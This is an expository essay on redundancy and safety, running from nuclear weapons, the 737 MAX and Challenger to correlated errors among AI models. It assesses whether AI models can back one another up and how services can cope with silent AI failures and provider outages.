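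### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the records of American nuclear forces. These forces were a favorable case for the Berkeley theory, because they had backup systems, strict discipline and a strong reason to learn from mistakes, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan examined how close they had come to one, and whether the safeguards were the reason it hadn't happened.

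On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

A 1968 crash in Greenland is stronger evidence for Perrow, because a safeguard against false warnings could have produced a very convincing one. The US Air Force worried that if it lost contact with its early-warning radar at Thule, it might mistake a broken link for a Soviet attack. It kept a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs circling nearby so that the crew could see whether the base was still there. On 21 January a fire broke out on board and the aircraft crashed a few miles from the base. The bombs'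 conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and cut off contact with the bomber at the same moment, as commanders would have expected in a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning had not made the weapons safe. He found that political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what the forces learned from such incidents. This finding counts more against the Berkeley theory than the near misses do, because, as Leveson and colleagues note, near misses could equally be evidence of a robust system. We cannot tell from Sagan's records whether the forces would have been safer with fewer safeguards. Sagan also wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the people involved had done better than anyone should reasonably have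 expected, and that the problems did not come from incompetence.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure, for reasons that apply to backups in general.

An added part brings new ways to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines, each of which might explode. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on any one of its $n$ engines, that each fails with probability $p$ on a flight, and that a share $c$ of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. With two or more engines:

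$$P(\text{loss}) \approx p^n + ncp$$

Suppose each engine has a probability $p = 0.001$ of failing, and each failure has a probability $c = 0.01$ of destroying the aircraft even if the other engines still work. A second engine then reduces the chance of losing the aircraft from 0.001 to about 0.00002, but a third raises it to 0.00003 and a fourth to 0.00004. Common-cause failures can make an extra backup nearly useless, but here each engine after the second increases the risk. Adding guards can create a similar problem. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a site with ten guards has a 1% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with a hundred has nearly a 10% chance.

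People may also do less when they expect others to act. In an experiment that the psychologists Darley and Latané published in 1968, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended. Of those who thought that four others could hear, 31% did. If five people each act with a probability of 0.31, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is

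$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84$$

Five bystanders would then be no better than one. The carrier crews seem to have avoided this problem even though a dozen people were listening for the same mistake, presumably because listening was each person's duty and they had all practised it. An extra inspector who assumes the previous one was careful is much less useful.

Finally, operators may use up the added safety by running the system harder, much as an insured firm may take less care. In the 1980s, German researchers compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and less carefully.

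All this shows that a backup can do harm, not that it usually does. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system on a computer, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation reflects its author's assumptions about how guards behave. The size of each effect has to be measured in the organisation concerned, which is rarely done.

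### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to push it higher, and the controls no longer felt as heavy as the rules required. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

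The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after take-off, and MCAS again forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

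MCAS had become more dangerous during its development. Boeing's original design required a second signal, from an acceleration sensor, and let MCAS move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later decided that MCAS should also work at low speeds, so it removed the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The company assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. But the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and the faulty sensor set off several warnings at the same time.

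Comparing the two sensors would have prevented both crashes, because only one of them was wrong each time. With this check, MCAS will not act when either sensor is broken, but pilots can fly the aircraft without it, and very few flights need it. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The corrected software compares the sensors, acts only once each time both show a steep angle, and cannot overpower the pilot.

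These crashes show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but they are weak evidence for Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. Engineers already knew that a sensor could fail and how to guard against it, so Boeing could have fixed the problem before the plane carried passengers.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, the second as a backup for the first. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept damage to the rings as normal.

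According to the design, hot gas should not have damaged the O-rings at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eaten into one of them. Tests showed that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, so the engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable. They then compared damage from later flights with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 gas got past the first ring on a cold day, and on another flight it burned through a first ring and damaged the second. Each time, engineers analyzed the damage and the shuttle flew again.

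Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Each decision was a small step from the last, and the people who made it followed NASA's procedures. Having a backup ring made this process easier. NASA had changed the joint's classification in 1982 because the second ring might not seal if the first failed, yet many of those involved continued to treat it as a backup. Leveson and colleagues write that the two rings did not fail independently, and that confidence in the second helped persuade managers to launch in the cold.

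The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their case looked weak because they compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which included a warm one. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 launched with the rings at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four launched at 63°F (17°C) or below. The air was at about 36°F (2°C) when *Challenger* took off.

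The commission emphasized pressure from managers more than Vaughan did. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after NASA challenged their advice, which is hard to call routine. Vaughan's account better explains the five years before that decision, when engineers who did not want to take risks repeatedly approved the joint. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier approvals left the engineers with little evidence to cite when they finally objected.

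A run of successful flights was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. A shuttle with a one in 25 chance of destruction on each flight would still have a 38% chance of surviving 24 flights, the number completed before the accident. The O-rings were also one of many unresolved problems. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 parts in the most critical categories, and it always flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

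### Reporting near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so an organisation that collects reports of them can learn without waiting for a fatal accident. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposed such learning as a way to reconcile Perrow's view with that of the Berkeley researchers, because an organisation may be unable to foresee every combination of failures but can still notice the early ones.

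American aviation adopted the idea after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) realised that pilots would not readily confess their mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. It therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but leaves NASA to run it. Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent NASA roughly two million reports. Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports, remove anything that could identify the sender, and warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

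A report also gives its sender some protection. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that

- the pilot sent the report within ten days,
- the violation was not deliberate,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

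NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The FAA's protection resembles the carrier's rule about stopping flights, but the carrier rewards people for speaking up about danger, while the FAA partly forgives people for causing it.

The reports are useful for learning how a mistake happens, but they are a poor measure of how often, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that a recent accident has made pilots more willing to report. NASA tells users that the number of reports gives, at most, a minimum for the number of incidents. Pilots also cannot report a hazard they do not know exists, and very few had heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash.

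A report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that airplanes and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. As with *Challenger*, the people in charge had become used to warnings that were already on file.

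### Has aviation proved the pessimists wrong?

Despite these failures, flying has become far safer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) estimated a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight worldwide.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
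| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. If added safeguards generally made complex systems more dangerous, we would not expect this result in an industry that has spent fifty years adding them. The result is still consistent with a weaker version of Perrow's theory, that some accidents will always happen despite safeguards.

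It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from safeguards. Some came from more reliable jet engines and better navigation and weather forecasts, which prevent failures rather than limit their damage. The safeguard with the strongest evidence is probably the ground-proximity warning, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain. American regulators required it after the TWA crash, and accidents of that kind, once among the main causes of death in airliners, became much rarer, though better maps and radar also helped. The evidence for near-miss reporting is even weaker, because it began at about the same time as many other changes and nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

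Differences in air safety between countries suggest that institutions matter a great deal. Barnett and Reig Torres found that flying was more than thirty times as risky in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although airlines in both fly many of the same types of aircraft. Older fleets, poorer airports and difficult terrain may explain some of the gap, but training, maintenance and regulation probably explain much of it.

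Aviation also has advantages that many industries lack. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in a fairly small number of aircraft types, so a fault usually appears while most of the fleet is still intact. A crash destroys one aircraft, or occasionally two, and independent investigators publish what went wrong. Regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type, as they did with the MAX, while the manufacturer corrects the fault. Commanders of nuclear forces, by contrast, have to prevent the first accident, because they may not get the chance to learn from it.

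## Can AI models back one another up?

A second engine protects an airliner because engines seldom stop, and when one does, the other almost always keeps running. A hospital can add a second AI model far more cheaply than an airline can add an engine. If the first model's provider goes offline, almost any model that runs elsewhere can take over. A model that answers promptly but wrongly is much harder to guard against, because nothing alerts staff to switch. The usual remedies are to let several models vote or have one check another, and both work only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

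### Measuring shared mistakes

If two models both get a four-option question wrong and each picked among the three wrong options at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time. Their agreement when both are wrong is how often they actually choose the same one. This matters for voting because wrong votes are more likely to win when they all go to one option than when they are split across three.

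This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. For that, researchers use the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, as insurers do for linked losses. If $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine models with a correlation of 0.4 provide about as much statistical information as 2.1 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 2.5. The figure does not directly predict how accurate a vote among the models will be.

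Redundancy effectiveness is closer to what a buyer wants to know. It is the share of the gain expected under independence that a vote actually achieves:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of one model}}{\text{reliability if independent} - \text{average reliability of one model}}$$

If single models succeed 88% of the time and voting would raise this to 95% if their failures were independent, a vote that reaches 91% achieves 3 of those 7 percentage points of improvement. Its effectiveness is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43.

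### The best models are not the most independent

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

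When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose them.

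In the two question datasets, models agreed more on their mistakes if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On Helm, agreement was about 14 percentage points higher when both models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about two points higher when they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy added about five points, a shared company about seven and a shared architecture about eight. The two most accurate models on the market are the obvious pair for a buyer to choose, but their mistakes are also more likely to match.

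Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

When AI models make the same judgements, people can lose backups they take for granted. A job applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can normally try another. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates whom the models were right to reject.

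Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judged which of two responses was better on the same 400 items. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two models were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With error rates of about 8%, this means two models are both wrong on about 5% of items, so when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. The equivalent figure for pumps and generators in nuclear plants is 10% or less. A majority vote among the three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

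### Programs written by AI

Programs are a useful test because researchers can run them on a million inputs and compare the results with those of programs written by people. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

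That is less than four times the number expected by chance, compared with ten times for the students' programs. But this comparison understates the AI programs' tendency to fail together, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for most of the 115 joint failures expected. Among the Rust programs alone, about five joint failures would be expected by chance, and there were 419.

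Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie nearly in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

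Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs, with majority voting. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group 131 times, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But much of the gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average single program would have failed only about 173 times. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has roughly one chance in eight of passing 200 tests and almost none of passing 2,000, so a longer entry test would have been an easier fix. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also produced eleven programs that passed the entry tests and then never failed, so a buyer who knew this could have used one of them without voting.

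*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, put the rest into groups of three or five, and let each group vote. A program or group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. The table gives the redundancy effectiveness.

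| What the group shared or mixed | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the instructions hardly helped. But even mixed groups achieved less than half the gain expected if their members failed independently. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

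Effectiveness measures how much voting adds to reliability, so the system with the highest effectiveness is not necessarily the most reliable. Groups of five programs from one model were more reliable (0.94) than groups of five from a mixture of models (0.91), because the strongest models had the most programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the same-model groups. The best pair of models reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 0.98 alone.

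The expected gain calculation also assumes that every test is equally hard. Some of the shortfall would remain even if the models had nothing in common, because of the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models share more failures with other models. In the July study they shared fewer, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models had in common. Kim and colleagues found the opposite with multiple-choice questions, as did Hossain and colleagues when they compared frontier models with weaker ones. The July study left out the largest models, which may explain part of the difference. A buyer should not assume that either pattern holds for a new task.

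### Fifteen models take a law test

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A vote among all fifteen was correct on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The vote gave all fifteen models equal weight and scored nearly ten points higher than their average of about 0.746. It did better than eleven of the models but worse than the other four.

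Weak models alone do not explain this. If fifteen models were each right 74.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If five models choose the right answer and the other ten split four, three and three among the wrong options, the right answer wins. If nine of those ten choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses nine to five.

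The 98.4% figure is less impressive than it looks, because fifteen people guessing at random would include at least one correct answer on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the questions. Manrique and colleagues write that the collective "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it. Scoring 98.4% would require a referee who picked a correct model whenever there was one, and that referee would need to know the answers already. On 43 questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right, and nothing in the votes showed which model to trust.

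A more elaborate voting rule would probably not have helped much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On this and two similar datasets, the best single model did about as well as the combined vote or better. Established methods, such as giving accurate models more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and what independent judges would have achieved.

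*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A system that picks one of their answers could therefore score no higher than 94.8% on these problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail only about 2% of the time, so testing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%.

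### Where the shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, so a mistake common in that material can end up in all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

Two companies' models may also share mistakes because one company adapted the other's base model or trained its own model to imitate the other model's answers. If developers all use the same tests to decide what to fix, a weakness that those tests miss can survive in every product. A hospital that buys two quite different models may also give both the same instructions and the same database to search, so one wrong entry in the database can mislead both.

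The contribution of each cause is less clear. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models the same kind of further training on people's preferences, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions that call for rough numerical estimates, models from the same family shared no more error than models from different families. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, which makes 30 models equivalent to about 1.65 with independent errors. Removing the questions with suspect answers changed the results very little, so errors in the answer key were not the main reason for the correlation.

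Shared training data could produce this pattern, but so could questions that are badly worded or hard for any reader. A developer could use different training data, but that would not fix an ambiguous question. In the law test, some of the hardest questions depended on documents the models had not received or on a court ruling too recent for their training, and extra votes could not supply that missing information.

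### When one model checks another

Firms increasingly use one model to write something and another to check it for mistakes. Ghanem applies the formula that Littlewood and Miller used for two different programs, treating the writer's mistakes and the checker's misses as the two kinds of failure. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy. On these, the writer makes a mistake 5% of the time and the checker misses 10% of mistakes. On the hard tasks, the rates are 55% and 90%. Overall, the writer makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and the checker's average miss rate is 18%, so if the two failed independently, mistakes would get through on 1.8% of tasks. They actually get through on 5.4%, three times as many, because the writer makes most of its mistakes on the hard tasks, where the checker is weakest.

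This checker would catch 82% of mistakes planted evenly across all the tasks in a test, but in use it would catch only 46% of the mistakes the writer actually made. Ghanem recommends comparing these two rates for each pair of models. He acknowledges that nobody has directly tested his broader claim that AI systems which write, defend and attack software will fail together if they share the same origins.

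Kim and colleagues show that a model can misjudge other models when it grades them against its own answers. The judging model accepts a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake, so it scores weaker models too high, especially those from its own company. It also marks a better model down for correct answers to questions that the judging model got wrong. A bank that used its current model to assess a more accurate replacement might therefore reject the replacement.

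A human checker is not automatically independent either. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its mistake. Deciding first and then comparing verdicts is safer.

The most independent check may be a much simpler tool. Ordinary software can recalculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, and it was not trained on the text that misled the model. Conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs are useful for the same reason. Each detects only certain kinds of mistake, and none will detect that the hospital asked for the wrong calculation.

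### When a second model is worth the cost

Mixing models reduces failures, and the best argument for it is based on how differently the models behave rather than on who sells them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Models whose answers compress well together share patterns of writing. Across ten tests, the pairs that wrote most differently shared about 48% less error, after adjusting for chance, than those that wrote most alike. Even these pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. The result is also a correlation, so it does not prove that choosing models this way would make a system safer.

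Choosing a model from a different company is a poor substitute for comparing the models' errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage improved performance by ten percentage points when its errors least resembled those of the model it replaced, but by only three when they were most alike. The experiment compared just six arrangements, so the pattern is only suggestive.

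Weaker models can be useful because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger group scored 91.5% on one dataset, below the 93.3% of the three best models voting alone, but on another it scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is simpler but less promising. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, and telling the model to use a different strategy each time did not solve the problem.

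Whether the extra models are worth their price depends on what a failure costs. In the July programming study, a vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 12% to 10%. That saves $20 per program if each failure costs $1,000, which may easily cover two more versions, but only ten cents if each costs $5. These savings are relative to an average program, and GPT-OSS alone failed only 2% of the time. A buyer should therefore find the best single model first, as Nogueira and colleagues advise, and pay for a vote only if the vote outperforms that model.

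Voting makes more sense when the buyer cannot tell which model is best. Someone who picked one of the fifteen models at random for the law test could expect a score of about 0.75, compared with 0.84 from the vote. The cost is also easier to justify for software than for individual answers, because the buyer pays to write each program once and can run it many times.

Even when a vote among models doesn't help, their disagreement can be a useful warning. Kohli's nine judges were right on 72% of 1,000 items, but on 90.9% of those where they all agreed. A service that can tolerate delay could accept the unanimous answers and send the rest to a person, much as the Gothenburg railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. But the judges were unanimous on only 319 items, so a person would have had to decide the other 681, and 29 of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

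A hospital also has to keep measuring how often its two models fail together. Showing that they rarely do takes thousands of checked cases, as with any other backup, but a provider may replace a model within months, and the hospital would then have to start again.

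## Can a service keep running without its AI?

If there is no second model, or the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, a service has to manage without AI, as a hospital ward does when it loses access to its records. Staff can switch to another way of working only once they know that the AI has failed. A server crash is obvious, but an AI model can fail while the technicians' monitoring screens show no fault.

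### Noticing the failure

Silent degradation is a failure in which a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a lender whose model scores loan applications. The lender starts to attract customers unlike those whose records the model was trained on. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores become steadily less accurate. The monitoring software checks only whether the model responds, so it reports no fault.

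The lender cannot easily check the scores either. It finds out whether a borrower repays only months or years later, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Shelby therefore recommends monitoring the inputs as well as the results, since the lender can see a change in applicants' incomes at once. Lenders should also test the model regularly on cases with known answers, and decide in advance how many mistakes count as a failure.

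Detecting a modest decline takes many cases. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong and the rate rises to 10%. In 400 cases, checkers would expect about 20 mistakes before the change and 40 after it. If they raise the alarm at 30, they will get a false alarm about once in fifty tests and miss a real decline about once in twenty-five. But a person who checks 20 cases a day needs 20 days to check 400, and a service that makes 1,000 decisions a day will make about 1,000 extra mistakes in that time. The time it takes to notice a silent failure may be most of the time it lasts.

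Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a failure in August and September 2025, when three faults in its systems made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic later said its own tests had missed the decline that users were reporting. A deployer is in a weaker position than Anthropic was, because it cannot see inside the provider's systems and the provider may change the model without telling it.

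### Can an agent's confidence serve as a warning?

It would be cheaper if the AI could flag its own doubtful cases for a person to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times each, and rated their confidence in each result from 0 to 100.

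The researchers first measured consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Five successes in five attempts at a task score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The Princeton group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average scores for the agents ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.85 if it got the same result all five times on three-quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. A hospital that tries such an agent once on each task will therefore see some successes that the agent may not repeat.

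An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency, so a high score doesn't mean the agent performs well. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time and still scored 0.80. An earlier version of the study understated every agent's consistency because its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results.

The agents' confidence ratings gave limited help in deciding which tasks to check. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that an agent reporting 80% confidence succeeds closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't show which tasks it is more likely to have failed. To be useful for this, the ratings have to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. When a success was compared with a failure, the agents had given the success the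 higher rating between 54% and 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54. If it failed 200 of 1,000 tasks, a person who checked 200 tasks at random would find about 40 of the failures. Checking the 200 tasks with the lowest confidence would probably find only a few more.

Most of the agents coped well when the researchers made their tools time out or return errors. Some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, so a service could get worse without any technical fault if its customers started phrasing their requests differently. Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and the airline set is very small. But the results give a deployer good reason to check outputs independently.

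### Outages and crowded alternatives

Ordinary outages are easy to notice. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the interface other firms use to access OpenAI's models were largely unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI had installed new monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers. Engineers soon identified the cause, but removing the software required the overloaded system.

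A deployer might switch to another provider during such an outage, if that provider has spare capacity. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT went down, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble the same morning. Journalists suggested that displaced ChatGPT users had overloaded the other two, although the companies did not confirm it. If three providers each serve a third of the demand and one fails, the other two must each carry 50% more than before, just as power lines must when one of three fails. A bank that tests its switch to a second provider on a quiet day does not find out whether the switch would work when other banks are switching too.

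The market for AI services is fairly concentrated. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. The three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Shelby points out that each firm may have chosen its supplier sensibly, but no firm can see how many others depend on the same one.

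### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) describes how two models became unavailable in June 2026 for a reason unrelated to servers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but gave no specific national-security finding.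 Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known.

Access returned in stages. The government partly cleared Mythos on 26 June while Fable remained unavailable, according to MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored both models the next day. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic had also added a filter to block the bypass, so customers got back a slightly different system and needed to test it again.

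There is little public evidence of how dependent organisations coped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration among cybersecurity and technology firms, but accounts of the episode do not show whether customers changed models, went back to manual work or waited. The suspension was also a fairly easy test, because few services can have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been public, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Hospitals would find it much harder to lose a model they had used for two years.

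Even so, the withdrawal lasted about a hundred times as long as the OpenAI outage, and spare equipment would not have shortened it. A second American provider might not have helped a foreign customer either. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. A broader order could have barred foreigners from several companies' models at once. For a European bank, a weaker model running on its own computers may be a better backup than a stronger one from another American company.

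### Financial rules that assume failure

Financial regulators already require firms to plan for losing the systems they depend on. British banks and insurers must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or largest disruption they will accept. They must also list what each service depends on and show that they can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible conditions. These duties have applied in full since March 2025, including to services that depend on AI.

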